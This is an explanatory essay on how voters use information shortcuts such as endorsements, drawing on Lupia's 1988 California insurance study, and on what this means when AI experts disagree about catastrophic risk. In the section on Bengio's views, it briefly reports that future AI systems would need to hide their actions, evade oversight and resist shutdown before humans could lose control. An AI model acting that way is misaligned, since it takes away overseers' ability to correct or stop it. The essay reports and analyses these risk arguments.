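# Information shortcuts and expert disagreement about AI risk

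## What information shortcuts are and why voters use them

An information shortcut, or heuristic, is a simple piece of information that a person uses in place of detailed knowledge when making a choice. For example, a voter who has never read a tax bill may know that her union opposes it and vote accordingly. Political scientists and economists have been interested in such shortcuts since the 1950s, mainly because surveys repeatedly showed that most citizens know very little about politics. In the United States, only about one person in two can identify the best-known cabinet secretaries, and about one in three knows who represents them in the Senate or the House, according to *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2001). Yet democracies seem to work tolerably well, and shortcuts are a popular explanation for this.

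The explanation depends on voters having someone worth copying. It is hard to say who that would be on the risks of artificial intelligence, because prominent AI researchers disagree about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe. A voter who wants to follow the experts therefore has to choose which ones. Whether shortcuts can still help her depends on why they help voters in general.

### Why a voter has little reason to study

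*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs 1957) gives the classic economic account. Even free information takes time to read, so sensible people keep learning only while the next piece of information is worth more than what they give up to get it. Someone who spends an evening researching televisions gets a better television, but a well-chosen vote changes the result only if the election would otherwise have been tied. Learning is therefore worth at most the benefit to the voter of the right side winning, multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the election.

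That chance is small, and statisticians can estimate it. A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, worked it out from state-by-state forecasts. The average voter had about 1 chance in 60 million of deciding the presidency. In the states where a vote counted most (New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado) it was about 1 in 10 million. Suppose a voter believes that the right winner would be worth $10,000 to her personally. Then:

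expected gain = 1/60,000,000 × $10,000 ≈ $0.00017

That is a sixtieth of a cent, while ten hours of reading costs her $200 if she values her time at $20 an hour. Moving to New Mexico would raise the gain to a tenth of a cent. Even a voter who values her own life at $10 million, and feels certain that the right result would save it, has an expected gain of only about 17 cents. Downs called this rational ignorance, which means not learning about an issue because the cost of learning exceeds the expected benefit to oneself.

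This calculation counts only the voter's own benefit, but people also care about others. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) presents a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that, in a simple majority election whose result is open, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than one in the number of voters. The total benefit grows with the number of people affected, which roughly offsets the lower chance of deciding a larger election. If the better winner is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth $500 to a voter who counts their gains as her own, which is a decent reason to spend an hour voting.

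Generosity is a weaker reason to spend ten hours reading before voting than it is to vote. Reading helps only if it turns a wrong vote into a right one, and often it won't, because the voter would have chosen well anyway or because ten hours are too few to settle a hard question. If the chance of a useful change of mind is 1 in 50, the expected benefit falls from $500 to $10, against a cost of $200. These figures are illustrative, and a voter who expected more from her reading, or saw much more at stake, could get a different answer. But the more technical the question, the longer it takes to reach a view worth having. Rational ignorance therefore still applies to generous voters, at least on technical questions.

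Downs accepted that some people have good reason to be well informed anyway. They may enjoy politics, expect a very close race, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government. Those who want to sway others matter most here, because the rest of the public hears from them. In Downs's account, they offer only the facts that favour their cause, so they can mislead without saying anything false. A voter who relies on what she picks up without effort, from the car radio or a chat with colleagues, gets much of it indirectly from people promoting a cause.

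### Low-information rationality and the kinds of cue

In *The Reasoning Voter*, the political scientist Samuel Popkin (1991) argued that voters do much better than choosing at random. He accepted Downs's premise that studying politics is not worth an individual voter's time. In his example, if everyone else spends an hour comparing the candidates while I spend mine deciding where to invest my savings, I get a better government and a better return as well. But he thought that people with little information still reason with what they have. They combine past experience, daily life, news and campaign talk, and check their opinions against those of people they trust. Popkin called this sensible use of small amounts of easily acquired information low-information rationality.

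Much of that information comes as cues. A cue is a signal of where a person or group stands that others use to infer what to think. The most familiar is the party cue, which comes from a political party or its leaders. Popkin described attachment to a party as a "default value", which a voter uses when she knows nothing more specific. Downs had already explained why a party's name might be worth relying on. A party that keeps departing from its declared ideology loses its voters' trust, so it has a selfish reason to stay fairly predictable. A voter can therefore compare two ideologies instead of dozens of policies.

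An endorsement is a cue in which a named person or group publicly supports or opposes a policy, candidate or claim. Lau and Redlawsk give the case of a voter who cares about policies affecting women. She could look up each candidate's record or find out whom the National Organization for Women has endorsed. To use the endorsement, she needs to know only the group's choice and her own opinion of the group.

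On technical questions the endorser is often an intermediary, a person or body that passes expert judgment on to the public. Scientists who speak in public, journalists and campaign groups all do this. An intermediary may add its own endorsement ("and so the bill should pass") or may only report what specialists think. In the second case the voter relies on it for an accurate picture of expert opinion, which she cannot easily check.

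Voters also take cues from opinion polls and a candidate's looks, and any of these shortcuts can mislead them. Lau and Redlawsk mention Governor Whitman of New Jersey, a Republican who supported abortion rights, whose party label would have misled voters who looked no further. An endorsement misleads when the group made it for a different reason than the voter supposes. Popkin's best-known example has a similar weakness. In 1976 President Gerald Ford, campaigning in Texas, bit into a tamale without removing the corn husk, and Popkin thought Mexican-American voters had good reason to conclude that Ford did not understand them. The political scientist Larry Bartels wrote in *The Irrational Electorate* (2008) that neither he nor Popkin knew whether those voters would have been right to think Ford less sensitive to their concerns than his rival Ronald Reagan.

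A doctor's advice is a more reliable cue. In a 1998 University of California, San Diego, press release about their book *The Democratic Dilemma*, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins point out that people take medication without knowing all the conditions under which it is harmful. A patient with an ordinary ear infection takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes. She can't evaluate the drug trials herself, but her doctor has the training she lacks and no reason to want her ill, and another doctor would probably prescribe much the same thing. In nearly every such case, she makes the same choice she would have made with medical training.

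### What it means for a shortcut to work

Shortcuts are usually judged by that comparison with what the patient would have done had she known. The informed benchmark is the choice a person would make with full relevant information, and a shortcut works when it leads her to that choice. The standard takes her values as given, so two voters who want different things from a tax law can each be well served by different cues.

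Nobody can observe how an uninformed person would have voted if informed, so researchers estimate it. Bartels compared well-informed voters in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with less informed voters who were otherwise similar, and treated the difference as the effect of information. Actual votes fell about halfway between the fully informed choice and a coin flip. Lau and Redlawsk used a less demanding test, which took each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and opinions of the candidates' performance as given and checked whether she had picked the candidate who fitted them best. According to Bartels, their later work on the same elections found that about 70 percent of voters had. The two results are closer than they look, because a coin flip in a two-way race would pick the best-fitting candidate 50 percent of the time.

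Bartels estimated that the popular vote differed by an average of three percentage points from what it would have been with fully informed voters, usually in favour of the incumbent. This suggests that mistakes don't fully cancel out across millions of voters, as they would if each voter erred independently, some one way and some the other. Shared cues can make this worse, because everyone who follows a bad one errs in the same direction.

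Lau and Redlawsk ran mock presidential campaigns and tracked which information people looked at. Nearly everyone used shortcuts at times. Shortcuts generally raised the chance of a correct vote among people who already knew a lot about politics, and lowered it among novices. If this holds outside the laboratory, shortcuts are least useful to people who know little about politics, even though they need them most.

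Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue (2023), in *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues*, argue that the long debate over whether shortcuts work stems partly from vagueness about what counts as a good decision. They avoided this problem by asking people to judge how members of Congress had voted, which is a matter of record. The public did badly, and state legislators did much better. Most political questions have no recorded answer to check against, and a forecast about a technology that is still changing certainly has none.

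### Agreement, apparent dispute and real disagreement

The ear infection was an easy case partly because any competent doctor would have said the same. Downs made a similar assumption when he explained why a well-informed electorate would force a government to serve its interests, adding in brackets "assuming that there is a consensus among the informed". How useful a cue is depends greatly on whether there is such a consensus and whether the public knows it, so it helps to separate three situations.

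When experts agree and the public hears that they do, it hardly matters which one a voter trusts, because any competent and honest expert will give the same answer. She can safely pick the scientist she finds most likeable.

Sometimes experts agree but the public hears a dispute. The scientific consensus on climate change, for example, reaches some people and not others. In *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), an April 2026 survey of 1,068 Americans by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, 68 percent thought global warming was happening and 16 percent thought it was not. According to a summary of the survey by the National Center for Science Education, about one in five mistakenly believed that scientists disagree a lot about this. The remedy is to report the agreement accurately. During the COVID-19 pandemic, media reports may have given the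 false impression that doctors were at odds over the vaccines. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) found in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* that telling people what doctors really thought led more of them to get vaccinated.

Sometimes experts really do disagree. Accurate reporting of their disagreement is still worth having, but a voter can't use it to decide whom to follow. If she uses the shortcut of asking an expert, she can find two with equally good credentials who give opposite answers.

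Most of the evidence in favour of shortcuts comes from easier conditions than the debate about AI risk. Either experts largely agreed, as with climate and vaccines, or voters could easily see what the sources of the cues stood to gain, as in Lupia's study of car insurance measures on the 1988 California ballot. The evidence is mixed even for familiar endorsers. Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, examined three ballot measures in North Carolina and California, with endorsers such as President Obama and the California Republican Party. Endorsements had a significant effect on the vote in seven of fifteen tests, and those effects were often large, changing the probability of a given vote by as much as 50 percent. Burnett and McCubbins also note that almost a thousand articles and books cite Lupia's study, and that scholars have drawn from this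 one election a general confidence in endorsements that Lupia did not express.

Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and others, 2026) drew on more than 100 AI experts, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. A group that broad should have found a consensus if there were one. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the experts' views vary widely on how likely AI systems are to come to operate outside anyone's control. A shortcut works if it leads people to the choice they would make if informed. Because nobody yet knows how things will turn out, "informed" has to mean knowing what specialists know today, including the best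 arguments on each side and how unsure the specialists are. By that standard, a cue that leaves a voter certain of disaster or certain of safety has probably failed her, even if it later turns out to be right. But voters don't need an exact probability to meet the standard, because they are choosing policies. One person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and another who puts it at 20 percent might both vote for the same safety law after thinking it through.

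## How an endorsement can stand in for knowledge

In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival plans for reforming car insurance, on a ballot with 29 propositions in all. The plans were technical, and probably few voters had studied them. Lupia (1994) reported in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* that badly informed voters could still vote much as better-informed ones did, provided they knew where the insurance industry stood. This is the best-known evidence that an endorsement can replace knowledge.

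### The 1988 insurance vote

The insurance industry sponsored two of the measures. Proposition 104 would have introduced no-fault insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays for her losses regardless of who caused the crash, and Proposition 106 would have limited the fees of lawyers who sue insurers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nader’s Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*, the state's trial lawyers sponsored Proposition 100, a state assemblyman and an insurance executive named Harry Miller sponsored Proposition 101, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sponsored Proposition 103.

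The industry spent more than $65 million, the trial lawyers $15 million, and consumer activists $2 million. The industry routed some of its money through groups that appeared to be on the consumer's side. On election night, the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader’s Prop. 103* reported that advertising had convinced many voters outside the Los Angeles area that Nader's measure might raise their rates. The measure still passed narrowly, and the other four failed.

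This was a good setting for a test. Neither major party had backed any of the measures, so voters couldn't simply follow their party. As the political scientist Cheryl Boudreau points out in *The Persuasion Effects of Political Endorsements*, nearly all voters also bought car insurance, so a researcher could reasonably assume they wanted lower premiums or better compensation after an accident.

In an exit poll, Lupia asked voters four questions to test what they knew about the content of the measures. In each, he named a policy, such as a ban on redlining (treating drivers worse because of the neighbourhood they live in), and asked which of the five propositions would introduce it. Four policies and five propositions gave 20 possible points, and he counted anyone with ten or more as well informed. He also recorded whether each voter knew the industry's position on each proposition.

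He then compared three groups. The benchmark group had high scores and knew the industry's position. The second group had low scores but knew the position, and the third had low scores and did not know it. On average across the five measures, the second group's vote differed from the benchmark by about 1 percentage point, and the third group's by 27 points. On Nader's measure, the gap was less than 1 point for the second group and 49 points for the third. Low scorers who knew what the insurers wanted voted almost exactly like the well informed, mostly against the insurers.

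### Was the benchmark group well informed?

The scoring favored voters who guessed. A voter earned a point for each correct answer, including each proposition she rightly left unticked. Since 13 of the 20 correct answers were blanks, a voter who skipped all four questions could have scored 13 and counted as well informed. A voter who ticked "don't know" got no points for that question. Simulated voters who guessed at random, avoiding only absurd combinations of answers, reached the ten-point mark 56 percent of the time, compared with about 71 percent of real voters. Many of the voters counted as well informed may therefore have been lucky guessers.

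A stricter score adds one point for a correct tick, subtracts one for a wrong tick and ignores blanks. If two points count as well informed, about half of the real voters qualify, while a guesser has about a 5 percent chance of qualifying. For both scores, the table uses the original data to show the gap, in percentage points, between each group's vote and that of voters who had high scores and knew the industry's position.

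| Measure | Low score, knew position: original | Low score, knew position: stricter | Low score, did not know: original | Low score, did not know: stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (trial lawyers) | 0.5 | 8.4 | 27.8 | 31.5 |
| 101 (Miller) | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 11.1 |
| 103 (Nader) | 0.6 | 3.4 | 49.4 | 35.8 |
| 104 (insurers) | 0.0 | 6.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| 106 (insurers) | 2.0 | 8.4 | 34.8 | 35.2 |
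| Average | 1.1 | 6.0 | 27.5 | 26.3 |

The main result still holds, but the match is no longer nearly perfect. Voters who knew only the industry's position were about 6 points from the benchmark instead of 1, still far closer than 26. Proposition 101 is weak evidence either way, because it was so unpopular that groups had little room to differ. In the Los Angeles Times poll that October, 11 percent supported it and 70 percent opposed it.

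More seriously, the original comparison left out a fourth group, the voters who had high scores but didn't know the industry's position. On the original scoring, they were 15 points from the benchmark on average and 26 points from it on Proposition 106. So knowing what the insurers wanted brought voters closer to the benchmark than knowing which measure did what.

This could mean that the four questions tested the wrong knowledge. A driver can know that a measure limits lawyers' fees without knowing how it will affect her premium, and she may learn more from the fact that insurers are paying for it. But perhaps everyone who knew the industry's position disliked insurers and voted against them, whatever else they knew. In that case the first two groups voted alike because they shared a cue, and their agreement doesn't show that the cue led anyone to the choice she would have made with full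 information. The exit poll can't distinguish between these explanations. It is good evidence that voters who knew an endorser's position voted very differently from those who didn't, but weaker evidence that they made the right choice.

### When to believe a speaker

The Californians who did well treated the insurance industry as an opponent. Lupia and his colleague Mathew McCubbins later developed a more general account of when a listener can learn from a speaker, which Lupia describes in his slides *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004). In their model, a voter chooses between two options, and a speaker, who is free to lie, tells her that the first is "better" or "worse" for her than the second. The voter doesn't know which option is better, whether the speaker knows, or whether the speaker gains from her choosing well or badly.

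A simple case shows how the last two of these interact. Let k be the chance that the speaker knows the answer, and c the chance that he shares her interests. A speaker who knows the answer and shares her interests tells the truth, and one who knows the answer and has opposite interests lies. Suppose also that a speaker who doesn't know is right half the time, and that the voter starts out with no idea which option is better. Then:

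chance that the statement is true = (k × c) + (1 − k) × ½

If a listener is 90 percent sure that a speaker knows the answer and 90 percent sure that he is on her side, his statement is true with probability 0.81 + 0.05, or 86 percent, and she should follow it. If she thinks he is equally likely to be for or against her, the probability is 50 percent however expert he is, and his statement is useless to her. It is also useless if he knows nothing, even if he is on her side. Lupia and McCubbins prove that in their full model, too, talk can inform the listener only if she thinks the speaker is more likely than not to share her interests and has some chance of knowing the answer.

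A listener learns nothing from the words of a speaker who is probably an enemy, because if he expected her to do the opposite of what he says, he would recommend the opposite of what he wants. Californians could still use the insurers as a guide because the industry's actions showed what it wanted. It had written its own measures and spent a fortune on the campaign.

Even a believable statement won't always change a vote. If a voter is 90 percent sure that the first option is worse, and the 86 percent reliable speaker calls it better, she should raise the chance that it is better from 10 percent to about 41 percent. That is still below half, so she should vote against it.

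Lupia and McCubbins consider three outside forces that can make up for a lack of shared interests. The first is a penalty for lying, which makes an opponent honest if it outweighs what he would gain from the lie. This is why courts punish perjury. Verification has a similar effect, because a lie that someone is likely to expose isn't worth telling. The third force is effort. If speaking up is hard, a person who does it anyway reveals that the outcome matters to him.

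Lupia (1994), in *The effect of information on voting behavior and electoral outcomes*, works through an example of costly effort in which all possible policies lie on a line from 0 to 999. Someone can put an alternative to current policy to a vote, but only by paying for the campaign, and voters can't see exactly what the alternative is. If the campaign costs so much that a change of less than 100 points would never repay it, any proposal on the ballot must be at least 100 points from current policy. A voter whose ideal is within 50 points of current policy can safely vote no without reading the proposal, since it can't be closer to what she wants. Other voters can infer from the expense only that the change is large, not which direction it goes.

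Speakers with a known bias can be useful in another way. Boudreau describes a 1985 model by the political scientist Randall Calvert in which a biased adviser is worth more to a decision maker than a neutral one, if she knows which way he leans. He usually recommends what she expects. But when he recommends an option she expected him to dislike, it must look good even to him, and his advice can save her from a large mistake. If a union that nearly always opposes trade deals supports one, its members learn more than they would from a neutral economist's support.

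### Being persuaded and being right

Whether a speaker persuades people depends on what they believe about the speaker, so false beliefs can keep them from learning the truth. A voter who mistakes a paid lobbyist for an independent scientist will be persuaded and may well be misled, while one who wrongly distrusts an honest expert rejects good advice. A study that measures only whether an endorsement changed people's minds therefore can't show whether it helped them.

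Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. Lupia and McCubbins paid people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. They couldn't see the tosses, but another participant, who didn't have to be honest, told them "heads" or "tails". When this adviser had seen the coin and earned money if they predicted correctly, people followed the advice and did much better than chance. Boudreau reports that people followed it at a similar rate when the adviser profited from their mistakes but faced a large enough penalty for lying, or a high enough risk that the experimenters would reveal the truth. When the adviser hadn't seen the coin, people ignored the advice. They seem to have understood the incentives quite well, but the experimenters had explained these to them, which nobody does in a campaign.

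With real endorsers, people have to judge the source for themselves. In a survey experiment with 1,464 respondents, Lupia and McCubbins asked whether spending money on building more prisons was a good idea. They first told some respondents that Rush Limbaugh, a conservative talk show host, supported or opposed the spending, and told others the same about Phil Donahue, a liberal one. The hosts most influenced respondents who thought the host knew a lot about the subject and usually agreed with them. Once those two perceptions were taken into account, it made little difference whether the host and respondent shared an ideology. However, respondents rated the host only after hearing his position, so some may have rated him highly because he had just agreed with them.

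People can also use an endorser they distrust. Boudreau describes a field experiment by the political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny in two elections for the Pennsylvania state assembly. A well-known liberal group had endorsed the Democratic candidates, and it let the researchers choose at random which voters it contacted. It told those voters that it had endorsed the candidate for supporting reproductive health care rights. Republicans who heard this became less likely to vote for the Democrat, especially if they paid little attention to politics. Democrats hardly changed, since 78 percent of them supported the candidate anyway. The group may therefore have hurt the candidates it endorsed while helping inattentive Republicans find the candidate who suited them. Because voters were contacted at random, the experiment avoids a problem with the exit poll, which is that voters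 who know an endorser's position may differ from other voters in many ways.

The signal is less clear when an endorsement doesn't fit the endorser's reputation. In an experiment by Monika McDermott, which Boudreau also describes, the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of labor unions, endorsed one of two invented candidates for Congress. When it endorsed the Democrat, his support rose among liberals and fell among conservatives. When it endorsed the Republican, support for the Republican didn't change. Under Calvert's model, a surprising endorsement should be the most informative kind, but participants may not have understood what this one meant, or may not have believed it.

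Trust in an endorser can also rest on something unrelated to the choice. In a San Francisco mayoral election, Boudreau and her colleagues found that voters who heard of an endorsement from a group of their own race or ethnicity seemed to treat it as a sign of whom people like them should support, not to use it to work out which candidate shared their views on policy. Being persuaded this way may be reasonable for someone who values representation by her own community, but the endorsement is an unreliable guide to a candidate's policies.

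### Do shortcuts work for ordinary voters?

The exit poll shows how people voted when they had a particular cue, but many voters have no such cue or have a bad one. Bartels's estimates for presidential elections, described earlier, cover the whole electorate. In *Uninformed votes* (1996) he used them to reject the optimistic hypotheses that cues let uninformed people vote as if they were fully informed and that any remaining mistakes cancel out.

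These results don't contradict the California study. There too, people who had neither the facts nor the cue voted very differently from the well informed, and an electorate containing many such people would show a large average error. Bartels had to assume that well-informed voters differ from uninformed voters of the same age, income, religion and so on only in what they know. If people who follow politics closely also have different values, his method counts some disagreement as ignorance. But his figures do rule out the most comfortable reading of the California study, that shortcuts are so plentiful that ignorance hardly matters.

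In Lau and Redlawsk's mock elections, shortcuts widened the gap between political experts and novices. Boudreau found the reverse in experiments that replaced the coin tosses with maths problems and measured people's maths ability by their scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. When a trustworthy adviser told them the answer, weak and strong students both improved, and the weak ones improved more. She then added a poll of what other people thought the answer was. When the adviser was right and the poll was wrong, the weaker students tended to follow the poll, and the gap no longer closed.

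The two findings are consistent if novices lack the ability to choose between cues. They do well when they have a single adviser with clear incentives. In a mock campaign, as in a real one, they have to decide which of many signals to trust, and that takes some of the knowledge the shortcut was supposed to replace.

The most direct challenge to the insurance study comes from a study of another Californian ballot measure. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins questioned 1,002 people in San Diego as they left the polls in November 2008. (McCubbins had also helped to build the theory.) Proposition 7 would have required utilities to get half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Electricity companies largely funded the campaign against it, which spent almost $30 million. The interviewers first asked whether people wanted much more renewable energy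 even if it raised their bills, and some minutes later asked how they had voted. The first answer gave a separate benchmark for each person's vote, which the 1988 poll lacked.

About 26 percent had voted against their stated preference, mostly people who favoured renewable energy and voted no. Knowing the facts made no measurable difference to how often people's votes matched their preferences, and neither did knowing that the electricity companies opposed the measure. Burnett and colleagues therefore rejected Lupia's overall model of how people vote on ballot measures.

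That conclusion is stronger than their data can support. Only 2.4 percent of the voters could answer all three knowledge questions, and in a group that small, only a very large effect would show up. Among supporters of renewable energy, the estimated share who voted in line with their preference ranged from 36 percent in one of the better-informed groups to 62 percent in the best-informed one, and even that difference could have been chance. Some voters may also have wanted more renewable energy but thought Proposition 7 was a bad way to get it. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have used a cue to decide and forgotten it by the time they left. Still, a cue that a well-funded campaign had advertised for months had no visible benefit in this election, so we can't assume that the 1988 result holds wherever an industry takes a side.

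Defenders of shortcuts reasonably reply to some of this criticism that nobody meets the standard of full information. Lupia points out that legislatures deal with hundreds or thousands of bills, and that most legislators rely on shortcuts for most of them. But legislators have help from committees and civil servants whose job is to find reliable advice. Lupia would give voters something similar by publicising endorsements and making it easier to see who pays for a campaign. Burnett and colleagues want better information on the ballot, in the style of a nutrition label, because people may not remember a cue when they come to vote. Both proposals would help voters who need to know who supports what, but would do less for those who already know that and can't tell who is right.

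### An AI researcher as the speaker

Suppose a well-known AI researcher says on television that the technology could kill a great many people. He can easily meet the conditions for persuasion, because viewers only have to believe that he knows his subject and wants what is good for them. A colleague who says the danger is imaginary can meet them just as easily. It is much more doubtful that viewers learn anything true from either one.

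Both researchers know a great deal about how AI systems work and where they fail. But the adviser in the coin experiments had seen the coin land, and nobody has seen how AI will turn out. An expert may therefore have a high k on how to train a model and a low k on whether its successors will cause a catastrophe. If we put k at 0.2 and assume that the speaker is certainly on the listener's side, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.4, or 60 percent. An entirely honest expert would then be only a little better than a coin toss. The 0.2 is a guess, and people who think the technical arguments are strong would choose a higher number.

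A viewer has to know quite a lot about a speaker to judge how far their interests match. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, researchers included, but researchers can still want different things from the public debate. One may own shares in an AI company, another may depend on grants for studying its dangers, and a third may accept more risk than most people would for the sake of faster medical progress. None of this proves that any of them is lying.

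The AI debate differs most from the insurance case in where the industry stands. Californians knew what the insurers wanted and could vote the other way. AI companies and AI researchers are on both sides of the argument about risk, so nobody can simply do the opposite of what the industry wants. Calvert's test is also hard to apply, because a listener who doesn't know which way the head of an AI company leans can't tell whether to be surprised when he warns that AI is dangerous. He may be speaking against his own interest, which would make the warning valuable. Or he may be advertising how powerful his product is, or hoping for rules that his smaller rivals can't afford to meet. A vote on a particular AI bill would be closer to the Californian case, because each company would have to support it, oppose it or stay silent.

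Outside forces such as penalties, verification and costly effort make a speaker more likely to be honest, but they don't give him knowledge he lacks. Verification is also limited, because journalists and other researchers can check a claim about what an existing system did in a test but can't check a forecast about the next twenty years in time for it to matter. Even afterward, the absence of a disaster wouldn't prove wrong someone who had given it a 10 percent chance. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to warn the public has made a costly effort, which is good evidence that he means what he says, but he may still be wrong.

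A voter is in a better position when people who disagree about the danger recommend the same policy. Boudreau describes a model by the political scientists Bernard Grofman and Barbara Norrander in which a voter knows that one endorser is to her left and another is to her right. If both choose the same candidate, she should choose that candidate too. The model assumes that views lie on a single line, which is only roughly true of opinions about AI. But if a researcher who expects catastrophe and one who thinks the fear is exaggerated both support a law requiring safety tests, a voter whose view lies between theirs has a good reason to support it too, without having to decide which of them is right about the risk.

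## What AI experts disagree about

Experts with nearly identical credentials disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger human civilisation. LeCun thinks the chance of this is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

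Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon AI could become capable of causing one, which harms deserve the most attention, and what governments should do.

### The best-known positions

Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. One of his main reasons is that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. Bengio puts less weight on a particular number and has argued that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he chaired, found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, so Bengio's warning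 is about systems that companies are still trying to build.

LeCun has argued for years that language models, the systems behind chatbots, understand too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He expects engineers to replace them with systems built around goals and safeguards that people choose, and to make those systems safer step by step, as they did with jet engines.

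Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptics of a different kind. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because companies and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. LeCun, by contrast, thinks the risk is close to zero, but a television debate might well put all three on the same side.

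Some researchers became more alarmed in 2026, often about timing. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and joined its board in September. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported on experts who had changed their minds and thought that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies at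 about 50 percent (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

Most of these statements came within a few weeks of each other. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how one researcher's resignation from Anthropic had just put AI safety in the news. Experts who still consider the danger remote have nothing new to announce, so a series of experts publicly changing their minds doesn't show that opinion has shifted across the field.

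### Four surveys

The views of famous experts show how far apart experts can be, but surveys are better for showing how many hold each view. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times since 2016. She explains its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran a rival survey from University College London, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Field questioned a much smaller group. The most recent forecasts come from a standing panel of AI experts, whose answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

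| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and a journal, October 2023 | Probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers, June and July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% of answers named existential risk |
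| Field | 111 AI experts, published in 2025 | Should technical AI researchers "be concerned about catastrophic risks"? | 78% agreed |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Probability by 2100 that AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The surveys ask about different outcomes. The institute's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is more than 800 million people but still far short of extinction. A future in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control to machines would count in the 2023 survey but not in the institute's.

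Most researchers the survey teams contacted didn't reply. About one in seven took part in the 2023 survey. Field got answers from 10 percent of the people he emailed, and O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6 percent. People with strong opinions may be more likely to reply, and it isn't obvious which side this favours. The answers also date quickly. The 3 percent figure appeared in March 2026, but researchers had given the answers behind it almost two years earlier.

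A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. The institute's median would be 10 percent if every expert said 10, or if nearly half said 1 and the rest said anything from 10 to 90. Its summary doesn't give the spread of answers to this question. The 2023 survey gives a better idea of the spread, with a median of 5 percent but a mean of about 16, because some people gave very high answers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Individual estimates can be far higher, and Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99 percent.

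### How 3 percent and 5 percent can both be true

Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5 percent chance that AI causes extinction and a 90 percent chance that criminals do serious damage with it. If a pollster asks for the probability of extinction, the median answer is 5 percent. If she asks what worries them most, all 100 may say crime. One newspaper could then accurately report that AI scientists see a 1 in 20 chance of human extinction, and another could accurately report that none of them named extinction as their biggest worry.

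The actual results are still hard to reconcile. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would probably put extinction first. But the most common worries in the London survey were malicious use (10.6 percent of answers), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Perhaps researchers worry about problems they can see coming or feel able to do something about. Or perhaps many people say "5 percent" just to mean "unlikely", and don't intend it as an estimate to use in calculations like this one.

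Something similar happens with the higher figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI company, a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with a 10 percent chance of a plane crashing, which nobody would accept. They take the figure as a measurement, when the speaker may have meant that they don't know the risk and are frightened by not knowing.

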